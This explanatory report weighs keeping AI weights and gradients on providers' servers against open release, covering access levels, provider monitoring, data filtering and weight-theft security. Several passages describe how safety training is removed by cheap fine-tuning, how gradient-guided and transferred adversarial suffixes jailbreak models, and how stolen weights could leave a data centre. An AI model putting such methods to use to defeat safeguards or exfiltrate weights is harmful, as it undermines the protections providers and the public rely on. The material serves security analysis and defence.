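# Keeping AI model weights and gradients on the provider's servers: security benefits, limits and costs for users

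## What does a provider keep back when it hosts a model?

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a short program that combines them with an input. The download page for a large Chinese model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, inspect it and train it further, even without the developer's consent.

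An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. A hosted model stays on servers the developer controls, and people send it text and read its output. Other programs reach it through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI's main GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are available to the public only as hosted models. Hosting keeps back more than the weights, as following a single request shows.

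### One request, one answer

When a user types a question, the user's application sends it to the provider, whose software usually adds its own instructions and may run the text through a classifier, a separate filter that looks for forbidden requests. The software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the model's layers, often dozens of them. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the resulting numbers, called activations, to the next layer. The model uses the same weights for every request, so only the activations change with the input.

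The model's last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The standard formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ converts each token's logit $z_i$ into a probability $p_i$. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The server picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and computes the next one. Many models produce a long reasoning trace this way before the answer, and providers often hide the trace or show only a summary. The provider may filter the finished text again before sending it to the user. The weights and activations stay on the server, and usually the logits do too.

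### One training step

Training changes the model's weights, whereas answering a question does not. Suppose the training text continues with the second of the three toy tokens, to which the model gave a probability of 0.24. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.41, and it would be zero if the probability were 1. Calculus gives the rate at which the error would change if each logit rose slightly: 0.67 for the first token, −0.76 for the second and 0.09 for the third. Raising the second logit and lowering the other two would therefore reduce the error. Continuing the calculation backwards through the layers gives one such rate for every weight in the model, and the list of these rates is the gradient. The training program then subtracts from each weight its rate multiplied by a small step size. With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.300 whose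 rate is 0.5 becomes 0.295.

Someone with the right access can use the same mathematics to compute how small changes in the prompt would affect the output while the weights stay fixed. Attackers can use this kind of gradient to search for prompts that defeat a model's safety training, and auditors can use it to find those prompts first. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists gradient-based attacks among the techniques that require more than access to inputs and outputs.

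Some providers offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers change a model without seeing its weights or gradients. The customer uploads examples, and the provider computes the errors and gradients and adjusts the weights, or a small set of extra weights called an adapter. The customer then receives a name to use when querying the changed model.

### The ladder of access

Between reading text and owning the file there are several intermediate arrangements.

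| Access | What the user gets | What stays on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The answer | Logits, activations, gradients, weights |
| Token probabilities | The answer, with scores for some or all candidate tokens | Activations, gradients, weights |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A changed model to query | The gradients, the original weights and the changed ones |
| Activations and gradients | Internal numbers for inputs of the user's choosing | The weights |
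| Full weights | The file itself | Nothing needed to run the model, though often the training data and code |

Casper and colleagues borrow three terms from software testing for this range. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives full access, including to the weights. They add a fourth category, "de facto white-box" access, in which users can run any analysis they like on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. Providers usually withhold gradients and weights together, but under this arrangement they could share the gradients and still keep the weights. However, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that access to activations and gradients makes a model easier to reverse-engineer.

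Papers define the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues allow fine-tuning only at the white-box and de facto white-box levels. An auditor therefore learns little from a promise of "grey-box access" until the provider lists the functions it includes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses a finer scale for its experiments, with the output at 0, logits at 1, the last hidden layer at 2, and so on back to the first layer, so access to activations spans as many levels as the model has hidden layers. The paper also reports that companies resist deeper access on grounds of trade secrets and privacy.

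Each level of access mostly includes the levels below it. Someone with the weights can compute the token probabilities, and someone with the probabilities can see what the model would answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Hosted fine-tuning fits this order less neatly because it lets users change the model without seeing inside it. A provider can offer it without showing any logits.

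*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out a broader scale of what developers release. The "gradient" here is the range from closed to open, which the paper divides into six levels. The first level is fully closed systems such as DeepMind's Gopher, which only the developer could study. The second is staged release, as with GPT-2, which OpenAI put out in four sizes over nine months. The third is hosted access through a simple interface, as with the image generator Midjourney. The fourth is API access, as with GPT-3, which lets outside programs call the model and may add functions such as fine-tuning. The fifth is downloadable models, and the sixth is fully open ones such as BLOOM, whose developers also released the other components. The more open a system is, the more outsiders can audit and the less the developer can control. Most of today's "open" models are only downloadable.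 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

### A file to copy and a tool to use

The best-known argument for hosting as a safety measure comes from *Structured Access* (2022) by Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford. Shevlane observes that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that can write an essay or sort social media posts when run on the right computer. Publishing the file gives people both. Hosting lets them use the tool without the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. Shevlane calls this controlled, arm's-length use "structured access".

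Shevlane argues that a provider cannot publish a model selectively and hold back only the dangerous parts, because a user who knows enough to put the model to good use also knows enough to put it to bad use. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. Users then either got nothing or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot. Information is also hard to take back, and recipients share it. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form before releasing the weights, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

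Structured access needs two types of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. In Shevlane's example, a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version of it. Use controls do not last without them, because a user with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and a user with the training code and data can repeat the training without the safety measures.

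Both sorts of control are possible in principle on a copy that runs on the user's own machine. Shevlane describes methods that make a model fail when someone changes its weights, that hide its structure, or that require a secret key before it works well. But the developer cannot watch how people use a local copy, and a determined owner has unlimited time to try to break these protections. Shevlane calls the effort "an uphill struggle", worth making mainly where a connection is unreliable, as in self-driving cars. When the model runs in the cloud, users have no local copy to modify, and the provider can monitor queries, close accounts, limit how many questions each customer asks, and change the rules when a new danger appears. It can also give different customers different rights. For example, OpenAI's Daybreak programme began offering two access tiers to approved computer security defenders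 in August 2026, according to the company's *Changelog*.

Hosting doesn't fully separate using a model from getting information about it, because each answer reveals a little about the model. Shevlane already listed training a copy on a model's outputs as a threat, and query quotas as one way to limit it. Providers can also host a model without keeping it entirely secret. Shevlane wanted them to let users fine-tune under supervision, and suggested that outside researchers could submit an analysis program for the provider to run on the model and receive the results.

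### Commercial reasons

When it opened its first API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the models: sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work; the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the files; and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. The first two reasons would apply even to a harmless model. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, which summarises the structured access argument, adds that laboratories may want to keep a competitive edge. Hosting a model protects both the public from misuse and the company's investment from rivals, so a company's choice to host is weak evidence about which motive weighs more.

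A developer can also have commercial reasons to release its model's weights. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own machines and help the company compete with American developers that keep their weights private.

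### What developers offer at the end of 2026

The strongest public models are available only as hosted services. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a composite index of benchmark results. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The comparison excludes any models that laboratories have built but not released.

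Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, at first only as a hosted service. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the company had promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot did so, and *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reported that organisations could now deploy the model independently.

Running Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is harder than downloading it. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, notes that the file takes up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and about 1.4 when compressed to half a byte per weight. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimate that running a model takes around 20% more memory than its weights alone, and put the price of an Nvidia H200 chip, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, at about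 $32,000. On those figures, the compressed version needs 12 chips, which would cost about $384,000 before servers and electricity. A customer of a hosted model pays by the token instead of buying chips.

Providers of closed models usually offer text plus whatever functions they choose to add, and they can later remove those functions. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, even existing customers will be unable to start new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning service after 6 January 2027.

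The main benefit providers claim for hosting is that they can still act after a model's release. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run copies on their own hardware. Keeping the weights in one company's hands should also make them harder for a thief or a rival to copy. The drawbacks fall mostly on users and outsiders. When OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said developers were asking for custom fine-tuning, more control over response times, models on their own premises, and full control of their data, in a statement reposted by Simon Willison (2025). Solaiman and colleagues add that a hosted model can change without notice, whereas a local copy stays the same. Researchers need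 the provider's permission to study a hosted model's internals. The provider also decides who may use the model and for what. Shevlane would address this concentration of power with outside governance of those decisions.

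## How does keeping weights and gradients on the server limit misuse?

Hosting could limit misuse in three ways. Users can't retrain the model to remove its safety training. Attackers looking for a prompt that defeats that training have to search without gradients. And the provider can see what people do with the model and block their access. The evidence for these is uneven. Many experiments have measured how cheaply people can remove safeguards from downloaded weights. The evidence on monitoring includes detailed cases but no reliable rates. The claim that withholding gradients hinders attackers rests mostly on argument, and some of the evidence counts against it.

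### Safeguards that users cannot remove

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, some of it dangerous, before its developer starts safety training. That training teaches the model to refuse certain requests but mostly leaves the earlier knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model.

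Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safety training with a little more training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this to Meta's chat models of up to 70 billion parameters with one GPU and less than $200. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced refusals in a range of open chat models to a single pattern in their activations. Disabling that pattern in a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing and required neither gradients nor a collection of harmful examples. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, removed the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and from the 8-billion-parameter version in five minutes for under 50 cents. Volkov estimates that the same work took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022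 and tens in 2023.

Those models had few or no defences against tampering, and researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to harden models. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such defences in *TamperBench*. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, then took the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, since a compliant model that has lost its abilities is not much use to an attacker. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

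Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial on larger models, size gave no protection. After training on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Training on harmless data also raised the scores somewhat, so a company that adapts a downloaded model to its own business can weaken the safeguards by accident.

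The hardened models did little better. The largest improvement came from TAR, which simulates tampering during training. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the hardened model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, designers often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but independent testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

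Some attackers would not need to retrain a hardened model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) tested TAR and a "self-destructing" design, which is meant to ruin the model if someone retrains it. Two attacks that involve no fine-tuning succeeded 16% to 96% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

Less public evidence is available on the largest open models. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a far bigger model than those above. With under $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, an expert cut the model's refusal rate on standard tests of harmful requests from 100% to 5%, and the model kept nearly all its abilities. The computing cost was much more than $2.50, but it would not deter anyone with a serious purpose.

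All these experiments measure whether a model will comply, not how much harm results in the world. Arditi and colleagues thought that their cheaper method did not substantially change the risk of publishing weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. But the experiments strongly support the narrower claim that someone who has the weights can remove a model's refusal training. Users of a hosted model cannot edit its weights this way, although they can still attack it through prompts and, where the provider offers it, through hosted fine-tuning.

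A provider that runs the fine-tuning can also defend the model by screening the examples, altering the training procedure or repairing the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues note that the developer of a downloaded model cannot enforce any of these defences. Only a provider that controls the training can limit the number of training steps and the share of harmful examples, and their results suggest that such limits matter. When they restricted the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful, one tuned defence reduced the harm score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same defence was largely ineffective against a full-strength attack.

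### Searching without a gradient

Suppose an attacker wants a string of 20 tokens that will make a model comply when added to a forbidden request. If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to change just one token. To find the best change by brute force, the attacker would have to run the model 640,000 times, then do it again for the next change.

A gradient removes most of that work. One backward calculation through the model estimates how each of the 640,000 changes would affect the probability of the answer the attacker wants. The estimates are rough, because the gradient describes very small changes and swapping one token for another is a large one, but they are good enough to produce a shortlist. The attacker's program can then run the model on the 500 most promising changes and keep the best, which takes about 500 runs instead of 640,000.

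An attacker who sees only text learns much less from a failed attempt than one with access to the weights and gradients. A refusal usually looks the same whether the prompt almost worked or was far from working, so it gives little hint about what to try next. Token probabilities would provide some of this information, which is one reason for a provider to withhold them. The provider can also charge for each query, count it and trace it to an account.

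Withholding gradients seems to make it harder for attackers to find text that gets a model to produce harmful output. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on the subject, which used gradients to guide the search for such text. On Vicuna, an open model, the strings it found produced 99 out of 100 harmful behaviours. In a stricter test, which required the model to output a particular harmful text, the search succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 25% for the best older method. But the older method also used gradients, so the difference shows the value of a better search and gives little indication of how much worse an attacker would do without gradients.

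The same experiment showed that a provider that keeps its gradients secret can still be attacked with strings built using another model's gradients. The researchers developed their strings on open models and then tried them on hosted models whose gradients they had never seen. The strings worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% of the time on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs and so resembled them. These figures are for models from 2023, and the team told the companies about the attack before publishing it, so the figures don't indicate how well it would work on today's services.

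Withholding the weights also seems to limit misuse more than withholding the gradients. In the *TamperBench* experiments, one attack altered the numbers inside the model as it processed a request, without changing the weights. On models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it did little damage compared with harmful retraining. The $5 method of removing refusals used no gradients but required the ability to edit the weights. If this pattern holds for larger models, a provider that let approved researchers compute gradients on its servers would take on less risk than one that published the weights.

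### Monitoring, bans and revocation

Shevlane argued for hosting partly because the provider can monitor queries and close accounts. Providers' own threat reports show how this works in practice.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. One involved a hacker group whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. The group used AI at every stage, including agents that checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote it until it went undetected. Anthropic says that in each case it stopped the activity, used what it had learned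 to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

This came too late for many of the victims. The espionage group had already taken mail records from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's API key for an AI service to attack other organisations for about three weeks, and broke into a French retail chain. In one of their intrusions, at a business software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. An investigation that takes days can't prevent a theft that fast, though it may prevent the next one. Preventing such fast thefts would require automatic filters that act before the model answers.

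Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Safeguards may be the reason, since Anthropic says they greatly reduce the harmful hacking that Mythos will do. The attackers may also have found the older models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

OpenAI's published cases show how much a provider can learn from people who use its service carelessly. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert operation whose operators asked ChatGPT to write and polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on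 other covert operations, which led OpenAI to conclude that there was a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. If the user had run a downloaded model instead, it would probably have produced the plan, and OpenAI would not have seen the request or the reports.

Banned users can come back or go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the company had banned a group of Russian accounts promoting a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. An earlier Russian operation, which OpenAI called "Stop News" and wrote about in October 2024, had already shown that a ban may achieve little. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the company was again banning accounts linked to the operation, and that the operators were also trying to make videos with other companies'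 tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work, in which case a ban by one provider removes only one of their tools.

The companies choose which of these cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones rather than typical ones. The cases are good evidence that providers catch some serious misuse that the developer of a downloaded model could not see. They can't show what share of misuse providers catch, because nobody can count the operations that went unnoticed. They also don't show how much harm a ban prevents once the banned user has switched to another model.

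A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can switch the model off, but nobody can recall weights that have been published. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute has called the growing hacking abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The difference matters most when someone discovers a flaw after release, as happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 9 November 2026, after Moonshot had released the weights, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they used a short bypass. Moonshot can try to block the bypass on its own service, but not on copies that other people run.

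### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer that wants to publish its weights can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. An attacker can remove a model's refusals with minutes of training, but would have to teach it anything it never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology by building a filter that searched each training document for terms associated with biological threats. One version removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In another, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on all of it.

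They tested the models on harmless biology questions that overlap with what a weapon-maker would need to know. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this throughout, and lasted more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid those other safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

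The attack was still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. That comes to about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, not counting the effort of collecting the text. The experiment shows that filtering raises the cost for an amateur, but it does not show what a well-funded group could do.

Filtering also did not stop the models from doing well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Adding a second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but none of the models withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it. The problem is more serious if the model can combine many sources or carry out steps that the person could not.

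Later studies agree that filtering resists retraining better than "unlearning", in which the developer tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, but they disagree about how much better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge after filtering whole documents took only 1.5 times as much training text as restoring it after unlearning. Removing individual tokens instead of documents raised the ratio to 13. Filtering's advantage grew with model size. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model to get worse at medical text while it learned everything else. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

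*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for models that learn the patterns of proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was stronger in larger models. But retraining on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing to retrain, so filtering delays the recovery of this ability for longer in a large model but does not prevent it.

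These language-model experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than the leading open ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a full-scale test, and the effect was much smaller. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from both the training text and the practice tasks, while trying to preserve the model's general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The released model therefore failed twice as often, 19% of the time rather than 9.5%, but it still beats its predecessor.

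Dangerous knowledge is probably easier to separate from general ability in biology than in hacking. The biology experiments removed facts that appear in a fairly small set of documents and that a general-purpose model can do without. Hacking draws heavily on the ability to read code, spot mistakes and try things until something works, so a filter that removed those skills would also remove much of what programmers pay for. If this explanation is right, filtering can partly substitute for hosting where the danger lies in specialised facts, but it is a poor substitute where the danger lies in general skill.

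A provider can also filter the training data of a model that it hosts. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could benefit from this weakness by connecting the model to a restricted database only for trusted biologists.

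## Can the weights still be stolen?

The protections of hosting last only until someone else gets the weights. An attacker can try to copy them from the provider's servers, or query the model and try to work them out from its answers. Copying would yield the whole model, and the leading developers are not yet secure against theft by the most capable states. Attacks that rely on queries have so far recovered only a small part of a hosted language model.

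### How attackers could reach the file

The standard reference on weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for the American research organisation RAND (2024). They interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and in government, and listed 38 attack methods in nine groups. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly against other kinds of target.

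Many of the listed attacks are ordinary hacking. Attackers exploit software flaws, steal passwords, break the system that checks permissions, or find a forgotten, unprotected copy of the weights. The breach of the password manager LastPass began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

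Other methods start with people, buildings or suppliers. Attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank. The hackers who stole customer data from the retailer Target first broke into its heating and air conditioning contractor. A spy agency can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. Anyone can buy a USB cable for $180 that gives remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

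A few ways of stealing weights are specific to AI. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a graphics chip's memory. That data could include model weights. RAND warns that AI software is probably less secure than other software because the field is young and developers work fast.

Any one of these methods might be enough to steal the weights, so spending heavily on one defence does not make up for neglecting another. RAND judged eight of them feasible for states but probably out of reach for criminals and insiders. It also thinks its list may understate the danger, because states develop methods that outsiders discover only years later.

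Weights are much larger than most secrets, which makes them harder to steal. An engineer can memorise a model's design but not a file of several terabytes. Few employees need to read the weights directly, since most can work through software that runs the model for them.

### Five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class.

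| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for reaching the weights, approval by at least two people for sensitive code changes |
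| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, except in production use |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. From SL3 up, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

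In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible. A company would have to develop some of the equipment first, and would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of detailed requirements for AI data centres.

The levels are expert judgements, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some also insisted that a few dozen employees at most should have access to the weights, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. A company that has every measure on the SL4 list can therefore say it follows expert advice, but it can't claim that it would withstand an attack by a state.

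### How secure the developers are

Anthropic has published the most detail. In its February 2026 risk report, it says its security programme protects the weights of its more capable models against most attackers outside government, including criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. The programme does not cover state operations aimed specifically at the company, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined by the company as those who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access.

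That last exclusion is large. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier critique of the companies' safety claims, objects that many outside attackers can hack an insider. A hacker who takes over an employee's computer may be able to do whatever the employee can do. By RAND's definitions, SL3 should also stop insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim covers only most of SL3.

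Anthropic's position had not changed by the summer. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's next report, Anthropic said that no frontier AI developer, itself included, could yet prevent theft by sophisticated insiders or by states using new chains of software flaws. It expected the problem to get harder as it added data centres with uneven security and as attackers' abilities grew faster than defences. It also pointed out that better safeguards on the hosted service give people who can no longer get what they want through it more reason to steal the weights.

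Outside estimates vary. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The earlier critique reported that Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2, and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above that. Outsiders rely mostly on the companies' own statements, and even Anthropic's August report, which listed ten security measures, blacked out the caveats on six of them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, notes that the policy's industry-wide recommendations include SL4, a level that no company is known to have reached.

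As of December 2026, no one has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a leading model's weights by breaking into the developer's servers. RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, Meta to researchers and Mistral to early customers, so the leaks are more evidence about the risks of sharing weights than about the security of developers' servers.

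Some intruders have gained access to AI companies' systems without reaching the weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use its restricted Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody took any weights.

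The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they know about never become public. Most intrusions by well-resourced groups go undiscovered for years.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Because the file of weights is so large, a provider can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it would take 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours, at a billion bits per second (1 Gbit/s), and about 93 days at a million bits per second (1 Mbit/s).

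However, a thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits, which halves the file in this example. Many large models also consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which handle any given token. RAND suggests that even a quarter of such a model might have dangerous abilities, and it advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size.

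| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (1 TB) | Four-bit copy (500 GB) | RAND's cautious assumption (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 5% of the full file per year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

The last row is RAND's example for SL4, where hardware enforces the limit. The looser limits only delay a theft, which helps only if someone notices it. An intruder who can stay hidden for years can wait 93 days.

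Strict limits also interfere with ordinary business. Limiting a one-terabyte model's output to 5% of its size per year would allow about 1,600 bytes per second, or roughly 400 tokens of plain text. That would serve a handful of customers at once, but a popular service has many thousands. This may be why RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work, and others said it was ineffective and very disruptive.

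The limits are easier to apply to a company's own researchers, who need flexible access to the weights but can work with small results. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB per researcher per month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take the full terabyte. RAND also suggests capping the number of accounts with a quota, for instance at 50. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take a four-bit copy in ten months, so the company would still have to watch how people used their quotas.

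Anthropic lists limits on outgoing data among its ten measures, without giving the rate. Researchers have proposed ways to make such limits tighter or harder to evade:

- A server that runs a model does one repetitive job, so unusual traffic should stand out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) adds that a company could compress the model's genuine answers, which would let it set a lower limit.
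- Images and other media take up much more data than text and could give a theft cover. The same paper suggests keeping the language model on separate servers that send out only its own output, and combining it with the other media elsewhere.
- *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that a server send a message only in reply to a matching request. A program hidden on the server could then not start sending data by itself.

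Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a storage device. For SL4, RAND therefore recommends that companies ban phones, laptops and USB sticks near the machines that hold the weights, and remove or block USB ports.

### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

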